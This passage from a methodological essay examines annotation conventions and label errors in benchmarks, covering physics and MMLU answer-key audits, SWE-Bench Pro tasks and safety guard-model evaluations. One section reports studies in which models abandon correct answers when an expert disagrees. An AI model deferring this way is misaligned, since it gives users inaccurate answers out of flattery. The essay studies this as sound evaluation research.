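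The physics audit shows what such a review can miss. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine questions from six benchmarks and trace each fault to its source. They attributed 194 faults to the questions or reference solutions, 95 to the scoring and only 19 to the model, GPT-5.6-Sol. But for four of the benchmarks, the physicists saw only questions on which the scorer had rejected every one of the model's attempts. One of the four was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. They removed 86 of its 202 questions as flawed, and the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. Removing any 86 questions on which the model scored zero would have raised its score to about 82%, whether or not they were flawed. Any flawed questions on which the scorer had accepted an attempt stayed in.

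Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter, and found 30 of them flawed. The model had originally scored 61% over four attempts per question. Perfect answers to the 20 sound questions would account for only 40 percentage points, so the scorer must have accepted some attempts on at least 11 of the flawed questions. A review of only the questions that the model always failed would have missed them. The main conclusion still holds despite the objection, because the model scored 87% after the physicists repaired the questions, with only one of the 50 left out.

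### TalkTag: disagreements under a single guideline

Venturini and colleagues trained a small language model on stories told by four- and five-year-olds and tested it on 687 held-back utterances. Its annotation matched the reference exactly on 643. In the blind review of the other 44, the reviewer found both annotations acceptable in 20 cases and preferred the model's in five. The review raised the share of acceptable outputs from 66.7% to 82.8% among the 87 utterances that contain an annotated error.

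The training data and the reference labels follow the same guideline, so the review found no difference in rules. The five cases where the reviewer preferred the model are probably label errors, and most of the 20 are probably ambiguities. So 25 of the 44 apparent errors were not clear model failures, even with one convention. In a cross-dataset test, it would be easy to blame cases like these on a difference in guidelines.

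The review also helped identify real model failures. Verbs such as "put" and "hurt" don't change form in the past tense. If a child says "he put it there", the annotator must use the rest of the story to decide whether the child dropped the -s from "puts" or used the past tense correctly. On new transcripts, the model repeatedly labeled uninflected verbs as missing an -s where the context required the past tense.

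Because nobody reviewed the 643 matches, the 82.8% has the bias described above. Venturini and colleagues designed their second review better in this respect. They ran the model on 13,637 new utterances and checked all 854 it had marked as containing an error, plus a random 2,200 it had left unmarked. Those 2,200 contained seven probable missed errors, which suggests about 40 among all the unmarked utterances. The model also produced 748 correct labels, which suggests that it found roughly nine in ten errors, compared with three in four on the test set.

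The new transcripts may have been easier. But they also had no reference labels, so the reviewers saw only the model's version, and when a program has found no errors in a sentence, a person may overlook one they would have marked on their own. This is a reason to have adjudicators label items before they see anyone else's answer.

### Wrong answer keys in MMLU

In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between models to find faulty answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the models' shared answer was right on 61 of those 63. The other six questions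 remain unresolved.

These are errors under the dataset's own rules, since an MMLU key should give the correct answer for its subject. One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer is that both fall, but GDP measures what a country produces, so buying an import doesn't reduce it. All 12 models chose an answer in which GDP doesn't fall.

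The 69 questions are highly selected, so they can't show how common wrong keys are. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) offers a better basis, because experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each subject, regardless of how models had answered them. Those experts had corrected the keys to 85 of the questions Yue and Vance used, and the 12 models had unanimously rejected the original key on only 34 of these, or 40%. The other 29 wrong keys that Yue and Vance found were on questions outside the earlier review. If unanimous disagreement catches 40% of wrong keys there too, those questions contain about 70 wrong keys, most of them still undetected.

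Unanimous models can also be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight model answers agreed. Judged by the answer key, 13.4% of these answers were wrong on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 79.0% were wrong on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be faulty, but probably not all. When the researchers asked again with counter-evidence in the prompt, answers that disagreed with the key changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases on three benchmarks, while answers that matched it changed in 3.3% to 5.5%.

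The models may also share a convention that the key doesn't follow. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed that a reaction releases 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in other units. An auditor who assumed the key was wrong whenever the models unanimously disagreed with it would count this difference in units as a label error.

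### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can change a program as requested, and scores the result by running hidden tests on the code. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken. The engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw any AI analysis.

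Some of these faults are errors by the benchmark's own rules, such as tests that accept an incomplete fix. This fault benefits the model, so a review of failed attempts alone would miss it. The engineers named it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for only 4.1%. Other tests check for details that the instructions never mention, so a solution can follow the instructions and still fail. This is closer to a convention mismatch. The 445 tasks that the filter passed did not go through the two reviews, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

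### Language models as adjudicators

Language models can relabel thousands of items cheaply, but they need controls. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 language models on medical questions and had another, Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether their free-text answers matched the key. Applying the same fixed rubric to every model's answers makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the judgements are correct. An evaluator can check them by mixing in items whose correct labels experts have already settled. Some should have deliberately altered keys, to test whether the adjudicator detects the errors, and others should be items that the tested model gets wrong, to test whether the adjudicator makes the same mistakes.

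A model may also judge by a convention that experts in the field don't use. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 supposedly found 872 major errors in published papers. An astrophysicist checked some of them. In the first, the model had objected to a claim that simulations match observations, but its correction relied heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. The astrophysicist thought the original claim was a little generous but supported by evidence, and not an error.

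The adjudicator should not come from the same model family as the classifier, if possible. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. Most of the findings had faded or disappeared, but models favoured their own output more strongly than before. Their preference for longer answers was weaker but still present, which is another reason to show the adjudicator only the bare labels.

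Model adjudicators also shouldn't know which label is the official one. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) measured how models revise yes-or-no answers after an expert disagrees. In 1,984 trials, Claude Sonnet 4 changed a right answer to a wrong one 395 times and corrected a wrong one 76 times. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 made three such errors and four corrections in 249 trials, but GPT-5.6-terra still changed a right answer to a wrong one 28 times in 250. An adjudicator this deferential would favor the dataset's label if it knew experts had written it, and would miss label errors.

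Before relying on a model to judge the whole sample, the evaluator should compare its labels with human adjudicators' labels on part of the sample. One overall agreement figure isn't enough, because a model could match people on the easy items and do badly on the rest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) grouped the items in three benchmarks by how much human raters agreed on them. For every criterion it studied, more than a third of the items had only partial or low consensus. Convention mismatches tend to involve borderline items, so the evaluator should report agreement on those items separately.

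## Sixth step: give the model the target's rules or a few of its labels

Relabelling can show that a model followed the source rule on items where the target rule differs, but not whether it could have followed the target rule. To find out, we can give the model the target guideline, or a few dozen target labels, and test it again.

If the gap closes, the model could probably already tell the relevant cases apart and lacked only the convention. A few dozen labels are unlikely to teach a classifier what a quotation is, but they may be enough to teach it that quoted slurs don't count. If the gap remains, a failure of the model is the most likely explanation, provided the model can follow written rules at all. Many classifiers can't, so this needs a separate check.

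### The test and its control

A language model can be given the target guideline in its prompt, but a classifier that takes no prompt needs labelled examples. In both cases, the items used for the final score must be new to the model.

Labelled examples teach more than the convention. They also show the model what target posts look like and how common positives are. The control is a second copy of the model that learns from the same target posts, labelled under the source convention. Suppose we do this with 30 posts for the model from the fifth step, which had an accuracy of 0.80 on the 1,000 posts:

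| Version of the model | Correct on the 860 agreed posts | Target label on the 140 disputed posts | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 783 | 17 | 0.80 |
| After 30 target posts with source labels | 830 | 10 | 0.84 |
| After the same 30 posts with target labels | 830 | 100 | 0.93 |

Of the 13 points of improvement, 4 come from the model adapting to the posts, and 9 depend on whose labels it saw. Without the control, we might credit all 13 to the convention. The 9 points all come from disputed posts, as we would expect if the model has learned the target rule.

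The two copies still get different shares of positive labels, because 20% of the posts are hateful under the source rule and 30% under the target rule. Refitting both copies' thresholds, as in the third step, shows how much of the remaining difference is due only to strictness.

A random sample of 30 posts may not include any examples of the rule we want to teach. It would include about four disputed posts on average, but more than half of such samples would include none of the 20 posts that are hateful only under the source rule. It is better to choose examples from the types we predicted from the guideline comparison, and to give both copies the same examples.

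Written rules also need a control, because a long prompt may make the model label posts more carefully whatever the rules are. We can check this by giving the model the source guideline in the same format. If that raises the target score just as much, the improvement didn't come from the content of the target rules.

### Fewer than 30 ratings per annotator

Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, adapted a speech emotion model to new annotators without retraining it. The model predicts how energetic (activation) and how positive (valence) a voice sounds. It was trained on a podcast dataset and has a separate output for each of 1,998 annotators, which predicts how that person would rate a clip.

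For every annotator in a new dataset, they ran all 1,998 outputs on clips that the person had already rated. They picked the output that matched those ratings best and used it, unchanged, to predict the person's ratings of other clips. The measure was the concordance correlation coefficient, which for two sets of ratings x and y is

CCC = 2 s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s_xy is their covariance, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. Identical ratings give a CCC of 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC drops if one person consistently rates higher than the other. The table gives the average per annotator on three target datasets.

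| Prediction | Activation: IEMOCAP | Activation: MSP-Improv | Activation: MuSE | Valence: IEMOCAP | Valence: MSP-Improv | Valence: MuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching output | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Random output | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 1,998 outputs | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Single-output model retrained on the target | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

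Choosing the output from fewer than 30 ratings per annotator worked about as well as using all of their training ratings, and most curves levelled off at around 15 to 20 ratings. This is less impressive for MSP-Improv, because its full set averages only about 42 ratings per annotator. The full set for IEMOCAP averages about 5,000, but that dataset has only four annotators.

The ratings only select among the model's existing outputs, so they can't have taught it to recognize emotion. For activation, the best-matching output beat the average of all outputs by 0.05 to 0.07, which suggests that matching individual annotators helps. For valence, the advantage was at most about 0.02, so averaging gives nearly the same result and needs no target ratings.

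The experiment lacks a control for the new recordings. IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv contain acted speech, and some outputs may predict ratings of acted speech better than others, regardless of the annotator. One could test this by using a different annotator's ratings to choose each annotator's output. If the predictions were just as good, choosing an output would be adapting the model to the recordings rather than to the annotator.

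### What guard-model benchmarks label

Guard models are a good case for this kind of test because their developers write down policies, and the policies differ. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, compare how several safety benchmarks define harm:

| Benchmark | What has a label | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | The prompt, the response and whether the model refused, each separately | Harmful content in any of 13 or so categories, judged separately for prompt and response |
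| HarmBench | The response | A clear instance of the harmful behaviour, as opposed to general discussion |
| JailJudge | The response | A breach of written rules in 14 hazard categories |
| BeaverTails | The question and answer together | An answer that fails to neutralise the risk in the question |
| ToxicChat | Real conversations with a chatbot | Toxic content, with a second label for attempts to trick the chatbot |
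| XSTest | The prompt | Harmful intent, as opposed to alarming words in a harmless question about how to "kill a process" |

The unit matters most when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, because the prompt is harmful but the exchange as a whole is safe. Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful requests and the chatbot refuses 60 of them. Labeling the prompts gives 100 positives, while labeling the responses gives 40 (assuming that harmless requests get harmless answers). A classifier that judged every prompt perfectly would have an F1 of only 0.57 against the response labels.

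Merging benchmarks also merges their conventions. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 items from four datasets. Two of the datasets contain only items labelled unsafe, and human annotators labelled the third. The fourth supplies 85% of the items, including all the safe ones. Its items are labelled unsafe if their highest score from Perspective, the toxicity scorer from the first section, exceeds 0.5.

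Harsh and colleagues conclude that some widely used guard models are dangerously conservative because they miss up to 75% of unsafe content, but a guard model may never have had a rule against some of that content. Llama Guard, from Meta, found 81% of the violent items and 12% of the profane ones. The list of 14 categories that Suleymanov and colleagues reproduce for Llama Guard 4 includes violent crimes but not profanity, so a convention mismatch explains the low figure for profanity well. It doesn't explain why the model found only 33% of the hate speech, which is on the list. Those misses may be failures of the model or items that Perspective scored too high.

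The cut-off for the Perspective scores also matters. Harsh and colleagues varied it from 0.3 to 0.7 and found that the ranking by recall stayed much the same at the top, but the ranking by F1 changed. Among the five models with the highest recall, Qwen Guard had the best F1 at a cut-off of 0.3 (0.82) and Granite Guardian the worst (0.69). At 0.7, the order of all five was reversed even though the models' outputs were the same, with Qwen Guard at 0.49 and Granite Guardian at 0.55.

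### One guard model with two settings

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an Alibaba guard model that labels items safe, unsafe or controversial. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. To create the controversial label, the developers split the training data in half. On each half they trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and applied both to the other half. They labelled an item controversial when the two classifiers disagreed, so the label marks items near the cut-off, whatever their topic.

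The table gives the largest model's F1 for classifying English prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict mode scores 15 points higher on Aegis, while loose mode scores 12 to 14 points higher on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. The developers suggest that the benchmarks follow different policies. Some label borderline prompts safe because the chatbot is expected to answer them safely, whereas others label any risky prompt unsafe. The choice of mode matters much less for responses, where the scores differ by less than 2 points on six of seven benchmarks.

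Switching modes is a very small adaptation test, since it gives the model one piece of information about each benchmark. A 12-point gain is good evidence that the model could already rank the prompts sensibly, but weaker evidence of a difference in policy, because a different share of harmful prompts can produce the same pattern. Suppose strict mode catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while loose mode catches 75% and wrongly flags 2%. If half of all prompts are harmful, F1 is 0.93 in strict mode and 0.85 in loose mode. If one in ten is harmful, F1 is 0.67 in strict mode and 0.78 in loose mode. Reporting the share of harmless prompts that each mode flags on each benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

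The published average for this model is 90.0, higher than either average in the table because it takes the better mode's score for each benchmark. A competing guard model, PolyGuard, averages 87.0 with a single setting, so Qwen3Guard leads only if someone picks the right mode for each benchmark. A user who knows their own policy can reasonably do that, but an evaluator should choose the mode from the benchmark's guideline or a separate labelled sample, not from the test scores.

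Other evaluators have to make this choice too. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, which put a smaller Qwen3Guard model first of 14 by recall, at 84%. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall to 47% and put the model tenth. Neither mode is better in general. On one multilingual test, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an average of 87.1 for the largest model in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. On another, RTP-LX, the Qwen Team reports 74.8 in loose mode and 92.1 in strict mode for the English prompts.

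Two modes also can't express a disagreement about only one kind of content. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival product, objects that users can't set a separate policy for each category or adjust the sensitivity gradually. Neither mode would suit a company that wants to be strict about self-harm and relaxed about profanity. If both modes score badly on a benchmark, the cause may still be a difference in rules that a single change of strictness can't capture.

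### Can the model follow a written rule?

Written policies can express such differences, but they only help a model that applies them. Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard, which looks up relevant policy passages and has one language model argue that a response breaks the policy, another defend the response, and a third give the verdict. Changing the policy requires no retraining.

The researchers compared versions with different policy texts on 300 responses from JailJudge:

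| Policy text | Accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy with Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| MLCommons policy and OpenAI's usage policies | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The MLCommons policy alone made almost no difference, although JailJudge's categories closely resemble it. Adding OpenAI's policies improved both versions by about 14 responses. The comparison with no policy is also imperfect, because the version without a policy scored responses on a different scale.

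In a second test, CourtGuard was given Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and classified 90 of 100 edits correctly. A plain language model with the policy in its prompt got 86 right. This shows that the system works on a new task, but not that it relied on the policy, since a language model may be able to recognize vandalism without it. Running CourtGuard without the policy would have tested this.

A policy that contradicts common sense is a better test. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label the same images under five policies. The annotators labeled none of the images unsafe under the most permissive policy, which allows nearly everything, and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. A model that applies the same standard of harm regardless of the policy can't do well under both. The paper reports that guard models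 trained on one policy often failed on the others and sometimes lost the ability to follow instructions at all.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends this with PolicyShiftBench, a set of 2,000 test cases built from 265 images and 28 policies. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in an educational picture that a family policy blocks. To produce the labels, three image models listed facts about each picture, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting. A program then took the majority answer on each fact and applied each policy's rule to those answers. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with 88% to 90% of them.

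The benchmark's policy shift score uses pairs of cases with the same image and type of risk but different policies, which lead to different correct verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right under both policies. The next table compares this score with ordinary F1, including F1 on UnsafeBench, which applies one fixed definition of unsafe images. All scores range from 0 to 100.

| Model | F1 on UnsafeBench | F1 on PolicyShiftBench | Policy shift score |
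|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model | 41.7 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 62.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 48.0 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 64.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Song and colleagues conclude that recognising unsafe images and changing the verdict when the policy changes are separate abilities. Their main example is GuardReasoner's F1 of 59.2, which is weak evidence that the model has the first ability. Its accuracy was only 52%, and flagging every image would give an F1 of about 67 if half the cases are unsafe.

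SafeGuard-VL is a better example. Piao and colleagues trained it from a Qwen2.5-VL model. It scores 21 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on UnsafeBench, but its policy shift score is no better. Random guessing would score about 25, because it would get both answers right a quarter of the time. A score of 4 therefore means that the model nearly always gives the same image the same verdict, whichever policy it is given.

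If adding the target's rules to the prompt doesn't improve the results of a model like this, the evaluator learns almost nothing about whether it can recognise the disputed items. The evaluator should first run a small paired test, using items whose label changes between two simple rules. If the model passes and the target's rules still don't help, it probably can't make the distinction those rules require. The evaluator can also ask the model about the relevant fact directly, such as whether a picture shows a medical setting, because a model that doesn't recognise the setting will fail the paired test however well it follows rules.

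### When developers relabel the benchmark

Suleymanov and colleagues also used CourtGuard to look for faulty labels. They took 1,785 items from eight benchmarks and reviewed cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the label. They changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. The audit changed 22 of 150 labels (14.7%) in the BeaverTails sample and 39 of 270 (14.4%) in the ToxicChat sample.

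Some of the changes correct plain errors. A BeaverTails answer that described foxglove and warned that it can be toxic had the label "unsafe", which is hard to defend under any policy. Other changes replace one convention with another. The auditors judged some ToxicChat conversations safe because they contain no chatbot response, but the original labels may have described the user's message. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that such changes don't make the original benchmark wrong, but they also describe the new labels as corrected and free of noise. A score on the new labels reflects both fewer label errors and a closer match between the labels and CourtGuard's policies.

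This is how the revision affected accuracy:

| System | Original labels | Revised labels | Additional correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B | 0.855 | 0.907 | 92 |
| CourtGuard with Llama-3-70B | 0.855 | 0.889 | 60 |
| Vote among several GPT-OSS-20B judges | 0.843 | 0.891 | 86 |
| Vote among several Llama-3-70B judges | 0.857 | 0.892 | 64 |
| WildGuard | 0.840 | 0.879 | 70 |

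Before the audit, the Llama vote was marginally ahead. Afterwards, CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B led by 1.5 points.

An audit of this kind can favour the developers' model even if every change is reasonable. Suppose models A and B each disagree with 150 of 1,000 labels. They share 60 of these disagreements, and each has 90 of its own. Suppose auditors would side with the model in a third of cases. If they review only A's disagreements, they change 50 labels. A gains 50 correct answers and rises from 0.85 to 0.90. B gains 20 on the shared items but loses 30 on items where it had matched the old label, so it falls to 0.84. If the auditors review both models' disagreements, both end up at 0.87.

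All the systems in the CourtGuard audit gained, so most of their predictions must have differed from the original label in many of the changed cases. But the gains varied more with the underlying language model than with the method. Both GPT-OSS systems in the table gained more than both Llama systems, and CourtGuard with Llama gained less than WildGuard. One would expect this pattern if the review had started from the disagreements of the GPT-OSS version. The auditors also saw CourtGuard's reasoning, which may have persuaded them in borderline cases. Requiring three votes reduces careless changes but doesn't help much if all three people have read the same argument.

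The blind relabelling in the fifth step would remove most of this bias, as long as the sample includes items on which the model and the label agree. People outside the development team should do the relabelling, under a policy chosen before anyone sees the scores. If there is only enough money to review disagreements, the auditors should review those of every system in the comparison. Developers should also publish the scores under both sets of labels, as Suleymanov and colleagues did, and list the label changes.

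Labels that don't depend on any model's disagreements are a useful check. For another part of the study, three annotators labelled a separate set of chatbot responses under the MLCommons policy. On the 795 responses in the pooled results, CourtGuard's best version had an accuracy of 0.918, compared with 0.919 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that reads a policy in its prompt. On the audited benchmarks, CourtGuard had led that model by about 5 points. The audit may not be why the results differ, because the two sets contain different material and GPT-OSS-Safeguard's prompt contained the same MLCommons policy that the annotators used. Still, the results on the smaller set don't support the claim that CourtGuard is more accurate.

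Similar caution applies to PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues developed alongside their benchmark. It leads the best outside model, Gemini 3 Flash, by about 21 points on the policy shift score, but its training data came from the same kind of image facts and rules as the test. Song and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping 12 of the 28 policies out of training, and the model still scored 70.4 on those. On UnsafeBench, which another team built, it led SafeGuard-VL by less than 2 points.

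## Designing evaluations whose scores can be interpreted

Much of the work in the six steps goes into recovering information that a dataset's creators once had, such as the annotators' instructions or individual votes. Publishing this information takes little effort, but other safeguards take more because they require new labels.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully the creators of language-model benchmarks treat construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the concept it stands for. A keyword search of 46,114 conference papers found 2,189 candidates. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 papers that introduce a benchmark.

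| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the concept | 78.2% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with others for similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Report uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) are of contested concepts such as harmlessness, which another benchmark could reasonably define differently. This percentage is approximate because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52.

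Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the concept, measure only that concept, choose representative items, state the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Their checklist also includes using metrics that reflect real variation in subjective labels and comparing the benchmark with existing ones. Differences in labelling rules belong in that comparison.

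*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, such a comparison should find that models' scores on them correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on benchmarks that measure something else. This is a weak check on annotation conventions, because a stronger model could score higher on two hate speech benchmarks even if their labels differ for every quoted slur.

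### Publish the guideline and the individual labels

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 reported 2,667 annotation tasks. Authors stated how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and described annotator training for 18.7%. The rates across the field may be lower, because the sample consists of papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. Authors also gave less detail when annotators were judging a model's output than when they were building a dataset.

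A guideline takes minutes to upload, and without it nobody can run the first step properly or, as Kim and colleagues did, give the rules to a language model. A company may want to keep its moderation rules private because people could use them to evade moderation, but it can still publish how the rules treat a few edge cases.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) describes four levels of release: the final label, the share of votes for each label, each anonymous annotator's labels, and those labels together with the annotators' backgrounds. Suppose five people split three to two on each of 100 posts. If the same two people are always in the minority, they probably follow a different rule. If the minority changes from post to post, the cause is more likely noise or ambiguity. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so readers need the individual labels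 to tell them apart.

Publishing annotators' ID numbers reduces their privacy. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) left these numbers out of a dataset of offensive tweets so that nobody could infer an individual's biases. Random ID numbers, with access on request, would be a reasonable compromise for most datasets.

### Label a shared sample under both conventions

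Benchmark creators can also do the double labelling from the second and fifth steps in advance. With three annotators for each of the two guidelines, labelling 200 posts takes 1,200 judgements, or about 20 hours at a minute each, plus training. Expert work costs far more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues put the cost of staff time for labelling and adjudicating 72 annotation tasks, with 26 fields each, at about €6,300.

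With such a sample, evaluators can score agreed and disputed items separately. Consider two source-trained models on 1,000 posts, of which 140 are disputed:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 860 agreed posts | 800 | 760 |
| Target label on the 140 disputed posts | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy by the target convention | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy by the source convention | 0.93 | 0.81 |

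Model B scores higher on the target labels, but it makes 100 errors on posts that both conventions label alike, compared with 60 for model A. Developers who want a model to adapt further might start with A. A platform that needs the target convention and has to choose one of them today should choose B.

A convention mismatch is still a failure for the platform using the classifier. If the platform's policy allows people to quote slurs in order to condemn them, a classifier that removes those posts is making errors there, even if it correctly applies the convention it was trained on. Knowing that the mismatch caused the errors helps the developer decide what to fix.

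Reporting both accuracies gives a range across conventions, here 0.81 to 0.93 for model A. This range is not a confidence interval, and its midpoint has no particular meaning. A range is most useful when the ranking depends on the convention, as it did when changing the judge of "faithful" reasoning changed which language model came first. One drawback is that leaderboards need a single number. Developers could also choose the conventions that give their model the best scores, so evaluators should name the conventions before they score anything.

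### Keep difficult items, and score them separately

A test set with few borderline items can also hide differences in convention. Leonardelli, Menini and their co-authors collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter. They trained BERT on sets of 900 tweets with the same level of agreement, and separately measured how performance depended on agreement in the test data. They also relabelled 1,173 tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most systems had an F1 above 0.90.

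| Annotators who agreed | F1 after training on such tweets | F1 when tested on such tweets | Average F1 of OffensEval systems on such tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Four of five | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Three of five | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

(The model in the third column trained on 1,800 tweets from the two higher levels.)

At least four annotators agreed on over 90% of the OffensEval sample, which helps explain the high scores. The labels on tweets that split the annotators three to two carried some information, since replacing them with random labels lowered F1 from 0.64 to 0.51. But adding those tweets to the other 1,800 training examples slightly reduced F1, from 0.755 to 0.745.

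Leonardelli and colleagues want test sets to include more low-agreement items. That would make differences between conventions easier to see, but scores on such items are harder to interpret. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a tweet offensive. When five annotators split three to two, the majority label is the likelier one only 60% of the time, so a model that always gives the likelier label would have an accuracy of 0.60 on those tweets. It is better to report scores on low-agreement items separately, and to collect more votes on those items if the budget allows.

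### Accept several labels where the rule does

When a guideline supports two answers, most annotation forms still force people to pick one, so a model can lose points for picking the other. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with letting annotators mark every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 posts have one right answer and 200 could go either way:

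| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 800 clear posts | 760 | 790 |
| Same choice as the annotators on the other 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Accuracy with one accepted label | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy when either label counts on the 200 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Model C scores highest under forced choice because its labels for ambiguous posts happen to match the ones the annotators chose. In an experiment in which five commercial language models rated toxicity, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation method could select a model that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected.

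With only two labels, accepting both for an ambiguous post gives every model full credit, so it is clearer to leave ambiguous posts out of the score and report how many there were. The annotators must mark them before seeing any model's output. Disputed items need different treatment, because if each convention gives a definite answer, accepting both would hide the conflict that the evaluation should measure.

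### Name the label after its dataset

Cohen and colleagues proposed naming the dataset in the label, as in "NIH Pneumonia", and other fields could do the same. A prediction could read "hateful (Davidson)", and a benchmark score could carry a note that it uses revised labels. This takes almost no effort, and it stops readers from assuming that two columns with the same heading measure the same thing.

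But the name means little to a doctor who hasn't read the dataset's documentation. Cohen and colleagues also suggest showing users the outputs of several models, along with where each model came from. A doctor would then see when models trained at different hospitals disagree about an X-ray, though not which is right.

### One scheme, several schemes, or a model of each annotator

Researchers disagree about whether to convert existing datasets with different conventions to a single scheme. A common scheme makes results comparable and lets researchers pool small datasets. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports practitioners' complaints that vendors interpret rules inconsistently and organisations lack shared standards, which leaves teams to harmonise the data before they can deploy a model.

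Conversion can discard distinctions, but it can't recover ones that annotators didn't record. If they noted whether each slur was a quotation, a program can produce labels under a rule that counts quoted slurs as hateful or one that doesn't. But if they recorded only "hateful" or "harmless", someone has to read the posts again. The doubts about OntoGUM show that even a careful conversion may not reproduce the intended guideline. When a concept is contested, whoever designs the common scheme decides the dispute for everyone who uses it.

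The second option is to keep the conventions separate and tell the model which one to apply. In the notation of the first section, Cohen and colleagues replace p(y|x) with p(y|x, c), where c is the context that the label depends on. Guard models that read a policy in their prompt work this way. This preserves every convention, but the model has fewer examples of each to learn from, and the user has to know which one they need. If c is just the name of a dataset, the model may also use it as a cue to that dataset's cameras or topics, so a gain from conditioning is weak evidence that the model learned the dataset's labeling rules.

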